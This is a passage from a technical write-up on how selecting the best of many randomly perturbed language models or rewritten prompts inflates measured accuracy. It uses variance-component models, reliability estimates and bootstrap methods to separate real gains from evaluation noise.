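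Yet a vote among 50 selected candidates raised this model's Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to over 90%. A vote can therefore perform well even when the scores of its members are heavily inflated.

The same caution applies to the comparison in which weight noise and logit biases were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs. Each score comes from a vote of 50 candidates on test questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two kinds of perturbation inflate the best single score equally. Logit biases did better on three of the other six pairs: Countdown with two Qwen models, by 7.2 and 3.6 points, and GSM8K with one, by 2.1. Weight noise did better by 0.7 to 2.8 points on the remaining three, two from a story task and one from a chemistry task.

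Finding two methods "indistinguishable" also doesn't show that they perform equally well. On MATH-500 with the smallest Qwen model, the measured difference was zero, but the 95% interval ran from −3.7 to +4.0 points. In three of the 22 pairs, all on the chemistry task, both methods scored exactly 31.9%, the score for always answering with the most common class. The intervals come from resampling the test questions with the perturbations fixed, so they cover only evaluation-set randomness. Including perturbation randomness would widen them.

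### Scoring the top candidates again

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports a search on 18 models. For each model, the search drew 300 perturbations at each of several noise sizes, usually six on GSM8K. It scored them on 32 prompts, then re-scored the best 20 on 64 new ones. The main text describes the result as the share of those 20 that still improve on the unperturbed model. Under the appendix's stricter condition, a perturbed model must gain at least 10 percentage points on the new prompts and still write fluently.

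On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the re-scored candidates met this condition, but the models differed enormously.

| Model | Share of the top 20 that passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
| Each of the other ten models | 3% or less |

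The design also avoids the inflation that would come from using the reported result to choose the noise size. Each share comes from one of three seeds, at the noise size that did best on the other two.

However, a 10-point threshold is a crude test with only 64 prompts. Suppose a candidate and the unperturbed model differ in correctness on 20% of prompts. A candidate with no true gain then passes about 4% of the time, one with a true gain of 5 points about 18% of the time, and one with a true gain of 10 points about half the time. A share of 3% is therefore about what luck alone would produce, but many candidates could still have real, modest gains even when few pass. If the unperturbed model already solves more than 90% of the prompts, no candidate can pass.

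Luck can't explain the highest shares, but selection may not explain them either. Gan and Isola found that on some tasks most random perturbations raise accuracy. If the unperturbed model loses accuracy to formatting errors that most perturbations fix, 20 candidates picked at random would also pass. Scoring 20 random candidates on the same 64 prompts would have distinguished this explanation from selection, as it did for OLMo.

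The search did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input. On average, 1.3% of the re-scored candidates passed. The search found at least one lasting improvement in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour.

### Fewer prompts and repeated selection

The most systematic measurements come from Hu and Tang's experiments with rewritten instructions. In their main study, a Qwen2.5 model read its current instruction and four mistakes made under it, then wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a small selection set. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used the same selection items throughout. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. They fixed their hypotheses before the runs began.

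The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types). The table gives the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy, in points, averaged over eight runs.

| Task and model | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
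| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Using sixteen times as many items cut the inflation by a factor of 4 to 13. This is within the range the theory predicts, from 4 when noise dominates to 16 when real differences dominate. With 16 items, the real gains could be negligible. On Banking77, for example, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

These figures don't carry over directly to perturbed weights. A model rewriting its own instruction makes deliberate changes, and after the first round most of them were harmful. The loop also compares only four candidates at a time, but it selects repeatedly on the same items, which adds to the inflation. With 16 items, the inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own luck. RandOpt selects only once, though from far more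 candidates.

The noise model applies only to instructions adopted in the first round, before the items had been used for any earlier choice. On average, it predicted the inflation in these instructions' gains well. It predicted overstatements of 9.0 points with 16 items, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256, and the observed values were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Its predictions for individual cases were much less accurate. With 16 items, it predicted 5.9 points for the smaller language model on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, but the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9, each from only four to six adopted instructions.

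In later rounds, each newly adopted instruction added less inflation than the model predicted (5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items). One likely reason is that part of the current instruction's score already came from luck on those items, so a new instruction had to beat an inflated score.

Hu and Tang also tested MIPROv2, an existing tool that proposes a list of instructions and searches it for the one with the best validation score. This is closer to taking the best of N, since later candidates are not built from earlier winners. The table shows by how many points the tool overstated the winning instruction's gain for Qwen3.5-4B.

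| Task | Validation items | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| TREC | 256 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The worst prediction is for TREC with 16 items, where ties were common. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine instructions shared the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting instruction.

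The formula was less accurate for GEPA, a tool that builds new instructions from earlier ones and reuses its validation items throughout. After 2,250 scored answers on TREC with 16 validation items, GEPA's validation score showed a gain of 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. The formula had predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, and the actual overstatement was 26.5. Wherever GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. The formula, which is for independent candidates, seems to allow too little for luck in searches that build on earlier winners, including Bayesian optimization.

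### Larger models

The inflation figures given in points above all come from models with at most 7 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading models. Qwen3.6-27B is the largest model with any re-scored candidates. Its 12% share shows that a few perturbations kept a large gain on new prompts, but not how much the best measured score was inflated.

Gan and Isola mapped perturbed Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion weights, using 1,000 perturbations of each. They found that the fraction of perturbations that beat the original model by a given margin rises with model size. But this fraction is based on measured scores, so it includes candidates that scored well by chance. If a candidate and the original model disagree on 20% of 200 prompts, a candidate with no true gain still has about a 7% chance of appearing to gain at least 5 points. Gan and Isola also sampled the answers for these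 maps, which adds more noise. The trend with size may be real, but the maps include no second set of prompts on which to check the winners.

In the theory, model size affects the inflation only by changing the ranking noise and the spread of true scores. A larger model whose answers rarely change under perturbation would have little ranking noise, but its true scores might also vary little. Most of the winner's small lead could then still be luck.

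## How much of the difference between perturbed models is real?

In the running example, the 1,000 measured scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, but the true scores have a standard deviation of only 2. Whoever runs the search sees only the measured spread, but can estimate the true spread from the scores on individual prompts, which the search has already produced.

### The table of marks

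Give each candidate a row and each prompt a column, and write in each cell the mark that candidate got on that prompt, 1 or 0. If candidates answer every prompt several times, each cell holds several marks. A *two-way random-effects model* splits the mark for candidate i's r-th answer to prompt j into five parts:

X_ijr = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijr

| Part | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average mark over all possible candidates and prompts | none |
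| a_i | How much better candidate i is than the average candidate | τ² |
| b_j | How much easier prompt j is than the average prompt | σ_b² |
| g_ij | How much better candidate i does on prompt j than a_i and b_j would suggest (the *interaction*) | σ_g² |
| e_ijr | Luck in a single answer | σ_e² |

"Random effects" means that the model treats both the candidates and the prompts as random draws from larger stocks. Averaging row i over n prompts, with R answers to each, gives the formula for measured scores used earlier, M_i = T_i + C + η_i. The true score T_i is μ + a_i. The shared error C is the average of the b's, which is the same in every row. The error η_i is the average of the g's and e's in row i, so

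ω² = (σ_g² + σ_e²/R) / n

Psychologists have long analysed such tables with generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate language learners' replies. It distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the replies, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to all of them. For perturbed models, relative error is the ranking noise, and absolute error is the ranking noise plus the shared error.

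The tutorial treats the rating models as random draws only if the conclusions are meant to hold for other models. The same choice arises for prompts. If only the prompts in the pool matter, the interaction between candidate and prompt is part of a candidate's real quality and not noise.

### Estimating the true spread

The calculation has three steps.

1. Compute the variance of the N row averages. C is the same in every row and drops out, so this variance is τ² + ω² on average.
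2. Average the marks within each cell. From each cell, subtract its row's average and its column's average, and add back the average of the whole table. Square what remains, add up the squares, and divide by (N − 1)(n − 1) and then by n. The result estimates ω². It equals the pairwise formula from Hu and Tang, averaged over all pairs of candidates.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference estimates τ².

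In the running example this gives 9 − 5 = 4, so τ is 2 points. The *reliability* of the measured scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, here 4/9 or 0.44. It equals h, the share of a candidate's lead that is real on average.

With one answer per cell, the estimate of τ² is also the covariance between two different prompts, calculated across candidates and averaged over all pairs of prompts. If candidates that solve prompt 3 are no more likely than the others to solve prompt 17, and the same holds for other pairs, then the candidates don't differ in general ability. In the running example, the correlation between two prompts averages about 0.004. That is too small to detect in a single pair, but the estimate averages over the 19,900 pairs that 200 prompts make.

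### Splitting the prompts in half

A cruder method gives the same answer and is a good check. It consists of randomly dividing the 200 prompts into two sets of 100, scoring every candidate on each set, and correlating the two scores across candidates. Halving the number of prompts doubles the variance of the ranking noise from 5 to 10, so the expected correlation is 4/(4 + 10), or 0.29.

That is the reliability of a 100-prompt score. The Spearman-Brown formula converts a half-pool correlation r into the reliability of the full pool:

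2r / (1 + r) = 0.57 / 1.29 = 0.44

The answer varies with the split, so it is better to average over many random splits.

Plotting one half against the other also shows which candidates produce the correlation. In the example with 950 similar candidates and 50 damaged ones, the overall reliability is 0.44, but among the 950 that could win it is only 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17. The best candidates in the GSM8K search by Cendra and colleagues also hardly differed in quality, so a single reliability for all candidates would overstate how well the search can tell the best ones apart.

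New prompts give a third estimate of reliability, which is also the fraction of a lead that remains on them. In the OLMo experiment by Dufour and colleagues, the best candidate gained 11 points on the selection prompts and the average perturbation gained 1.7 on new questions, so the best candidate probably led the average one by about 9 points on the selection prompts. If the top-ranked candidates as a group led by 6 points there, their lead of 0.3 points on new questions implies a reliability of about 0.05. This estimate is rough because 0.3 points is within the margin of error, but it is far below the 0.44 in the running example.

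### Too few candidates

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of candidates. With 1,000 of them and normally distributed scores, the variance of the row averages has a standard error of about 4.5%, so the running example would give τ² = 4 ± 0.4. With ten candidates it would give 4 ± 4.2, which is useless. (Both margins cover only luck in the perturbations, not in the prompts.)

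The ranking noise is much easier to estimate, because every cell of the table contributes to the estimate. The same is true in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks marked by language models. Its noise estimate has tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while its estimate of the spread between systems has one fewer than the number of systems. The resulting uncertainty can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks, each with four kinds of scaffold (the software that runs a model as part of a larger system). The estimated reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

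When τ is small, the estimate of τ² can be negative, even though a variance cannot be negative. This happens with the table of three candidates and four prompts in the first section. Its row averages have a variance of 208 squared points and the estimate of ω² is 764, so the estimate of τ² is 208 − 764 = −556. The invented true scores in that table have a variance of 25.

A negative result means that the data can't distinguish the true spread from zero, not that the spread is zero. With 1,000 equally good candidates and ω² = 5, the estimate of τ² would be 0 ± 0.22 and would come out negative about half the time. An estimate near zero would still make a τ above about 0.7 points unlikely. Anyone averaging over several searches should keep the negative values, since replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

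### Prompts that come in groups

The estimate of ω² assumes that a candidate's luck on one prompt is independent of its luck on the next. Prompts that come in groups, such as five questions about the same passage, break this assumption. A candidate that happens to misread the passage may get all five wrong.

Suppose the 200 prompts form 40 groups of five, and the interactions within a group have a correlation of 0.25. The actual ranking noise then doubles, from 5 squared points to 10, and the variance of the measured scores rises to 14. But step 2 of the calculation still estimates the noise at about 5, so subtracting it gives τ² = 9 instead of the true value of 4, and a reliability of 0.64 instead of 0.29. Splitting the prompts at random causes the same error, because questions about one passage end up in both halves.

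The remedy is to average the marks within each group and use the 40 groups as columns, or to keep each group together when splitting the prompts. Wang omits Evan Miller's 2024 correction for such groups but calls it potentially impactful. The groups matter only if new prompts would come from new groups. If users will keep asking about the same 40 passages, a model's skill with those passages is a real advantage.

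### Repeated answers

With one answer per cell, the interaction can't be separated from the random variation in a single answer. τ can be estimated without separating them, but deciding how to reduce the noise requires it, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three repeats per cell.

Wang's data variance and prediction variance correspond to these two parts. For the difference between two typical candidates, they are 2σ_g² and 2σ_e², respectively. If we average each model's K answers to a question and subtract one average from the other, the variance of these differences across questions overestimates the data variance. An average of K answers still contains 1/K of the prediction variance, so even two models with equal chances on every question would appear to differ from question to question.

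Wang corrects this by estimating the leftover part from the scatter among the K answers and subtracting it. With five answers per question on MATH-500, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because it has the same direction on every question.

Three of Wang's measurements bear on perturbed models.

- For two models of similar accuracy p, the total variance of the difference in marks is usually close to p(1 − p). At 60% accuracy this is 0.24, not far from the 0.20 in the running example.
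- Two training runs that started from the same checkpoint took SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The standard error from questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from answer sampling. This pair is probably a closer analogue of two perturbed candidates than two unrelated models would be.
- On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, most of the noise came from answer sampling at temperature 0.8 and from questions at temperature 0.2. The total was similar at both temperatures.

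Adding new prompts reduces both parts of the ranking noise, whereas resampling answers to the same prompts reduces only σ_e², so resampling makes sense mainly when labelled prompts run out. Suppose four fifths of the running example's ranking noise comes from answer sampling, roughly the proportion Wang found on MATH-500. Sampling five answers to each of the 200 prompts would cut ω² from 5 to 1.8 and raise the reliability to 0.69. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts takes the same computation but would cut ω² to 1.0 and raise the reliability to 0.80.

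The balance looks different for a single model's score. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, scored four models on XQuAD, a set of reading questions in several languages, with five answers per question. Depending on the model, resampling the questions gave an average standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, and resampling the answers gave 0.4 to 0.8. The questions matter more here because some are harder than others, which cancels out when two candidates answer the same ones. (Resampling questions also picks up some luck in the answers, so the questions' own share is smaller than these figures suggest.)

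If a language model marks the answers, it may favour some candidates' style. More prompts don't reduce this error, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, but more judges do.

### Greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, a candidate's perturbation determines its answers, apart from small differences in rounding between runs. σ_e² is then practically zero, and repeating the evaluation gives the same marks, but the ranking noise may be as large as before.

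If the model is equally inclined towards a right and a wrong answer on a prompt, candidates that sample their answers each get it right half the time. Under greedy decoding, each perturbation fixes the answer, so about half the candidates always get the prompt right and the rest always get it wrong. We can still infer almost nothing from a right answer about how a candidate will do on other prompts. Greedy decoding has only moved the randomness from e to g, which would explain why the total noise on CRUXEval hardly changed with temperature.

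Noise estimated only from the variation in scores between runs on the same prompts leaves out the interaction between models and questions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models and its noise as the variation between late checkpoints of one training run, both relative to the average score. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger ones. That comparison uses the same questions throughout, so luck in which questions were chosen matters less. For perturbed models, the same definition would count the interaction as signal. In the running example, the highest and lowest scores among 1,000 equally good candidates would differ by about 14 points.

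### Are good perturbations common?

Gan and Isola claim that good perturbations are common around large models. They base this on the *solution density* δ(m), the probability that a random perturbation scores at least m above the unperturbed model. The measured density rises with model size, but it also counts perturbations that reach this margin by luck.

Suppose no perturbation in the running example has any real effect. The difference between a candidate's measured score and the unperturbed model's then has a variance of 2ω², or 10 squared points. The normal curve puts about 6% of candidates at least 5 points ahead. (The 7% in the previous section allows for scores coming in steps of half a point.)

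The 6% is an average over many prompt pools. In any one search, all 1,000 candidates are compared with the same unperturbed model, so any chance error in that model's score affects every comparison and doesn't average out. If its score is too high by one standard deviation of ranking noise, only 0.06% of the candidates pass the 5-point margin, compared with 11% if it is too low by the same amount. Drawing more perturbations would make each of these figures more precise but wouldn't remove the error in the unperturbed model's score.

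The measured density can be too high even when candidates really differ. If τ is 2 points and the average candidate is as good as the unperturbed model, 0.6% of candidates are truly at least 5 points better, but the measured density would average 9%.

All this depends on the number of prompts. Gan and Isola used the first 200 training examples for their searches and the full test sets for evaluation, but they don't specify which set the density figures come from. With the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, only about one candidate in 40,000 would pass a 5-point margin by luck, and the measured density in the example with real differences would be 1.7%.

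Noise could also create or hide a trend with model size, because it is greatest when about half the answers are right. The table shows how many candidates would pass a 5-point margin if no perturbation had any real effect. It uses Wang's p(1 − p) rule, 200 prompts and the accuracies Gan and Isola report for the unperturbed Qwen models.

| Model size | Countdown accuracy | Pass by luck | GSM8K accuracy | Pass by luck |
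|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.1% | almost none | 39.9% | 7% |
| 1.5B | 6.7% | 0.2% | 58.8% | 8% |
| 3B | 10.0% | 0.9% | 79.8% | 4% |

Luck alone would make the density rise with size on Countdown but mostly fall with size on GSM8K, so a rise on GSM8K is better evidence of a real effect.

The measured density is even harder to interpret when no margin is required. Gan and Isola report that the share of perturbations matching or beating the original model rises from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, as the models grow from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. If perturbations had no real effect, about half would match or beat the original, whatever the number of prompts. The share would reach 64% if the original happened to score just 0.36 standard deviations below its expected score, or 0.8 points in the running example.

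This kind of luck cannot produce a share of 0%, so perturbations do damage the smallest model on GSM8K. Part of the rise may therefore occur because larger models tolerate random changes better, not because more of the changes improve them. Gan and Isola also found that density increased at positive margins, which is evidence that better tolerance is not the full explanation, though those figures contain noise too.

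### Are perturbed models specialists?

Gan and Isola also claim that perturbed models are specialists, each good at some tasks and worse at others. They scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, converted the scores on each task to percentile ranks, and correlated the ranks for every pair of tasks. Their measure, *spectral discordance*, is 1 minus the average correlation. It is 0 if all tasks rank the perturbations in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated on average. They found that spectral discordance rises with model size.

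Noise lowers correlations as well. If two tasks have independent errors,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability on task 1 × reliability on task 2)

Suppose two tasks have identical true rankings and the scores on both have the running example's reliability of 0.44. The measured correlation between them is then 0.44, or 0.43 when calculated from ranks. If all seven tasks were like this, the discordance would be about 0.57 even though none of the candidates was a specialist.

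Reliability also depends on the size of the prompt set. With the other inputs of the running example unchanged, it would be 0.84 on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 0.55 on the 300 MATH-500 questions that Gan and Isola kept for testing. The rise in discordance with model size is also ambiguous. A perturbation that damages a small model probably hurts it on every task, which makes the rankings agree across tasks. If larger models are damaged less, that agreement disappears and discordance rises, even if no perturbation has become more specialised. But noise alone cannot raise discordance above 1 on average, so a value clearly above 1 would be evidence of real trade-offs between tasks.

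The plots that accompany this measure have the same weakness. One plot draws a line for each perturbation's percentile rank across the seven tasks. These lines would be jagged even if the ranks were pure noise, with an average gap of 75 percentile points between a perturbation's best and worst rank, so jaggedness alone doesn't show the specialisation that Gan and Isola infer from it. Another plot colours the perturbations by groups found with k-means, an algorithm that divides any set of points into as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the points form natural clusters.

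These calculations don't rule out real specialists. A better test could use the existing per-prompt scores. It would split each task's prompts in half and correlate the perturbed models' scores on the halves, both within each task and between tasks. If the tasks depend on the same strengths and their scores are about equally reliable, the correlations within and between tasks will be about the same. If the perturbed models are specialists, the correlations within tasks will be clearly higher.

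## What do independent batches and resampled prompts each measure?

A repeated best-of-N search can use new perturbations, new prompts or both. Across repetitions with new perturbations on the same prompts, the spread in the best measured score shows how much that score depends on which candidates were drawn. With resampled prompts, the spread shows how much it depends on the evaluation prompts. Neither spread measures the inflation from selecting the highest score, because that inflation raises the score in every repetition.

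### New perturbations on the same prompts

A *batch* is a set of N perturbations drawn independently of every other batch. Perturbation randomness can be measured by scoring several batches on the same pool, taking the best measured score from each, and computing the standard deviation of these scores. This can be done without extra computation by splitting a search with 5,000 candidates into five batches of 1,000, for example, as long as every batch has the same mix of noise scales.

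In the running example, measured scores on a given pool have a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 1,000 normal draws has about 0.35 times the standard deviation of a single draw, so the best scores of different batches have a standard deviation of about 1 point.

Suppose the pool is 2.6 points easier than average, which is one standard deviation of the shared error. The best measured scores then cluster around 72.3%, and five batches estimate their average to within about half a point. But the winners' true scores average 64.3%. Of the 8-point gap, 5.4 points are inflation from scoring each winner on the same prompts used to select it, and 2.6 points come from the easy pool, which all the batches share. Adding batches therefore measures the 72.3% more precisely without reducing the gap.

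Giving each batch its own fresh pool of prompts would raise the spread to 2.8 points, because prompt difficulty would also vary. The average best score would still be 5.4 points too high. Detecting this inflation requires testing each winner on prompts that weren't used to select it.

The winners' true scores also vary more than their measured scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points instead of 1. The best measured score is stable because, among 1,000 candidates, one nearly always scores close to 9.7 points above average. But the true scores of candidates with the same measured score still vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

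Cendra and colleagues report results that show this pattern. In five RandOpt runs on MATH-500, with the 1.5-billion-weight model and 1,000 candidates, the winners' scores had a standard deviation of 0.67 points on the selection prompts and 3.09 points on the test set. The running example would give 1.05 and about 2.4 points if the test set has 300 questions, as the reported percentages imply. Test scores vary more than true scores because they have their own ranking noise. Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 35%, so the agreement is reasonable. The test scores varied more than the selection scores in six of the seven RandOpt settings on GSM8K and MATH-500.

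The estimated inflation in this setting was 6.5 points, while the standard error of the average selection score, calculated from the selection scores alone, was 0.3 points.

### Redrawing the prompts

There are usually too few labelled prompts for a second pool. The *prompt bootstrap* simulates one by resampling prompts from the existing pool. It uses only the table of scores, so it doesn't require rerunning any models.

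1. Draw n prompts from the pool with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Recompute every candidate's average on this redraw, counting a prompt twice if it was drawn twice. All candidates get the same redraw.
3. Record either the new score of the original winner or the highest score among all the candidates.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and look at the spread of the recorded scores.

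All candidates must share the same redraw so that prompt difficulty cancels between them. Wang illustrates this with the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified from the previous section. When each run got its own redraw of the questions, the difference between the runs could not be distinguished from noise. With a common redraw, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

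Prompts that come in groups should be resampled in groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested language models on sentences built from templates. Its bootstrap first draws templates, then draws sentences within each chosen template.

Of the two options in step 3, keeping the original winner shows how precisely the pool measures one fixed model. The winner's average score over many redraws is its measured score, so this version of the bootstrap cannot detect inflation. In the running example, the winner's score has a bootstrap standard deviation of about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of 63.3% to 76.1% around a measured score of 69.7%. An interval built this way would contain the winner's true score in only about 62% of searches, because its centre is 5.4 points too high on average.

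Choosing again in every redraw imitates the whole search, including its tendency to favour lucky candidates. The imitation is imperfect because the scores in the pool already contain noise and the redraw adds more:

- Measured scores have a variance of τ² + ω² = 4 + 5 = 9 across candidates.
- A redraw adds new ranking noise with a variance of about 5, which brings the total to 14.
- The highest of 1,000 scores is then on average 3.24 × √14 = 12.1 points above the mean, compared with 9.7 on the actual pool.

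The recorded best scores are therefore centred 2.4 points above a number that was already too high. Their spread of about 2.9 points is much more accurate, since truly new pools would give 2.8 for the same candidates.

The bootstrap also yields an estimate of the inflation. In a redraw, the pool stands in for the whole population of prompts, so a candidate's score on the pool plays the part of its true score. The estimate is the best score on the redraw minus the same candidate's score on the pool, averaged over redraws. By the inflation formula, with 9 in place of τ², it comes to

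3.24 × 5 / √14 = 4.3 points

The true inflation is 5.4. The estimate is too low because the bootstrap treats all the variation in measured scores as real, so it uses a true spread of 3 points instead of 2, and a larger true spread means less inflation. Under the normal model, the estimate equals the true inflation multiplied by √((τ² + ω²) / (τ² + 2ω²)). This factor is 0.80 in the running example, approaches 1 when real differences dominate, and falls to 0.71 when there are none. Dividing by the factor corrects the estimate, but only if the scores are roughly normal.

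Counting how often the original winner wins again is misleading for the same reason. In the running example, that candidate wins about 20% of the redraws, but it would win only about 4% of the time if the same 1,000 candidates answered 200 new prompts.

### Scoring the winner on the prompts left out

Redrawing 200 prompts with replacement leaves out about 73 of them. The left-out prompts did not affect which candidate scored highest on the redraw, so that candidate's score on them is not inflated by the selection.

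*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) applies this idea to ordinary machine learning, where a researcher trains many configurations of a model and keeps the best. The method starts from a table of each configuration's predictions on examples outside its training data. For each redraw of the examples, it picks the configuration that does best on the redraw and scores it on the examples left out. The estimate is the average of these scores.

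The method reuses the table without retraining any models. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) points out that the alternatives retrain every configuration and repeat the selection for each new split of the data. Perturbed models need no training, so the table of scores from a single search is enough.

The left-out score is slightly pessimistic, and the reason is again the extra noise. When some prompts count two or three times and others not at all, the ranking noise in a candidate's average doubles, from 5 squared points to 10. That is the noise of a pool of 100 prompts, so each redraw chooses about as well as a search with half the prompts would. The true score of its winner averages

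3.24 × 4 / √(4 + 10) = 3.5 points

above the mean, compared with 4.3 for the candidate chosen on the full pool. The left-out prompts measure this 3.5 without inflation.

The next table compares the estimates, in points above the average candidate. The second column is for the running example, where the true spread is 2 points, and the third is for candidates that are all equally good.

| | τ = 2 | τ = 0 |
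|---|---|---|
| Best measured score | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| Best score on a redraw, choosing again | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Best measured score minus the bootstrap estimate of inflation | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Left-out score | 3.5 | 0 |
| True score of the chosen candidate | 4.3 | 0 |

The result is too high after subtracting the bootstrap estimate and too low with left-out scoring, so the true value lies between the two. Left-out scoring has the advantage of showing no gain when there is none.

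The left-out score still has two limits. Different redraws choose different winners, so the score measures how well the search does on average, not how good the particular model it returned is. The left-out prompts also come from the same pool, so if that pool is 2.6 points too easy, the left-out score is 2.6 points too high.

### Combining batches and redraws

With several batches and many redraws, the variance of the best measured score can be split into two parts by the law of total variance:

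total variance = variance across pools of the average best score + average over pools of the variance between batches

The first part is evaluation-set randomness and the second is perturbation randomness. The first part uses the average over all the batches that could have been drawn on a given pool. A researcher has only a few batches, so their average also varies between redraws because of chance in the particular candidates drawn. The procedure below estimates this extra variation and subtracts it.

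```
Input: B batches of N candidates, with marks on the same n prompts

for each batch b:
    best(b) = highest average mark in batch b on the actual pool
batch_part = variance of best(1), ..., best(B), dividing by B - 1

for r = 1 to R:
    draw n prompts with replacement (one redraw for all batches)
    for each batch b:
        Y(b, r) = highest average mark in batch b on this redraw
    m(r) = average of Y(b, r) over the batches

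for each b and r:
    D(b, r) = Y(b, r) - m(r) - (average of batch b over all redraws)
              + (average of all Y)
remainder = sum of D(b, r)^2 / ((B - 1)(R - 1))

prompt_part = variance of m(1), ..., m(R) - remainder / B
total       = batch_part + prompt_part
```

With five batches in the running example, the averages m(r) have a variance of about 7.3 squared points. The remainder is about 1.5, and subtracting a fifth of it (0.3) from 7.3 gives a prompt part of 7.0. The batch part is 1.1, so the total variance is 8.1, and about 86% of it comes from the prompts. The corresponding standard deviation is 2.8 points. With a single batch, we could not estimate the remainder, and the prompt part would come out as 8.5.

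The batch part uses the actual pool because the redraws add noise that would raise the estimate from 1.1 to 1.7. The batch estimate is rough because the five batches give only one number each. The prompt part uses 200 prompts and is accurate to about 10%.

The 86% also depends on how we count the luck that comes from perturbations happening to suit the prompts in the pool. This part of the luck in a best-of-N search can't be attributed to the perturbations or the prompts alone. The next table shows it separately for the running example.

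| Source of variation in the best measured score | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that are easy or hard for every candidate | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Perturbations that suit this particular pool | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Batches that would score higher on any pool | under 0.1 | 0.2 |

Drawing new batches on one pool measures the variation in the second and third rows, while drawing new prompts for fixed candidates measures the variation in the first and second. The second row therefore counts as perturbation randomness in one design and as evaluation-set randomness in the other. It accounts for almost all of the 1-point spread between batches. Averaging each batch's best score over many pools would reduce that spread to about 0.2 points. An unusually high best score in a batch usually reflects a better match to these 200 prompts rather than a better model.

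### Resampling candidates and prompts together

It is tempting to skip the bookkeeping, redraw the rows and the columns of the table at the same time, and read the total uncertainty off the result. Statisticians have studied this for a simpler quantity, the average of the whole table. Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, compares the true variance of that average with what two kinds of bootstrap report. In the notation of the previous section, with one answer per cell and the luck in that answer counted in σ_g²:

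| | Variance of the table's average |
|---|---|
| True value | τ²/N + σ_b²/n + σ_g²/(Nn) |
| Redrawing single cells | (τ² + σ_b² + σ_g²)/(Nn) |
| Redrawing rows and columns | τ²/N + σ_b²/n + 3σ_g²/(Nn) |

Resampling individual cells treats all 200,000 marks as independent, so in the running example it would give a standard deviation of 0.1 points instead of 2.6. Resampling rows and columns gives 2.6. This method counts the interaction variance between rows and columns three times, but that has little effect because the variance is tiny after averaging over 1,000 candidates.

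The triple counting has the same cause as the bias of the prompt bootstrap. The row and column averages both already contain some interaction noise. Resampling the rows reproduces the noise in the row averages, resampling the columns reproduces the noise in the column averages, and combining the two adds a third portion.

*Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) proves that no resampling scheme can estimate this variance consistently in all cases if the scheme doesn't depend on the observed values. An unbiased estimate adds the mean squares for rows and columns, subtracts the residual mean square, and divides by the number of cells. Resampling cannot reproduce this estimate because it can be negative, and the variance of a set of resampled averages cannot. The failure matters most when there is little difference between rows or between columns, because almost all the variation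 then comes from the interaction.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, extended the row-and-column method to incomplete tables with unequal variances, such as 100 million Netflix ratings by customers who had each seen a few of the films. Redrawing single ratings from the Netflix data would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,000. Owen suggests either correcting the triple counting by subtracting twice the single-cell variance, which can give a negative result, or accepting an interval that is slightly too wide.

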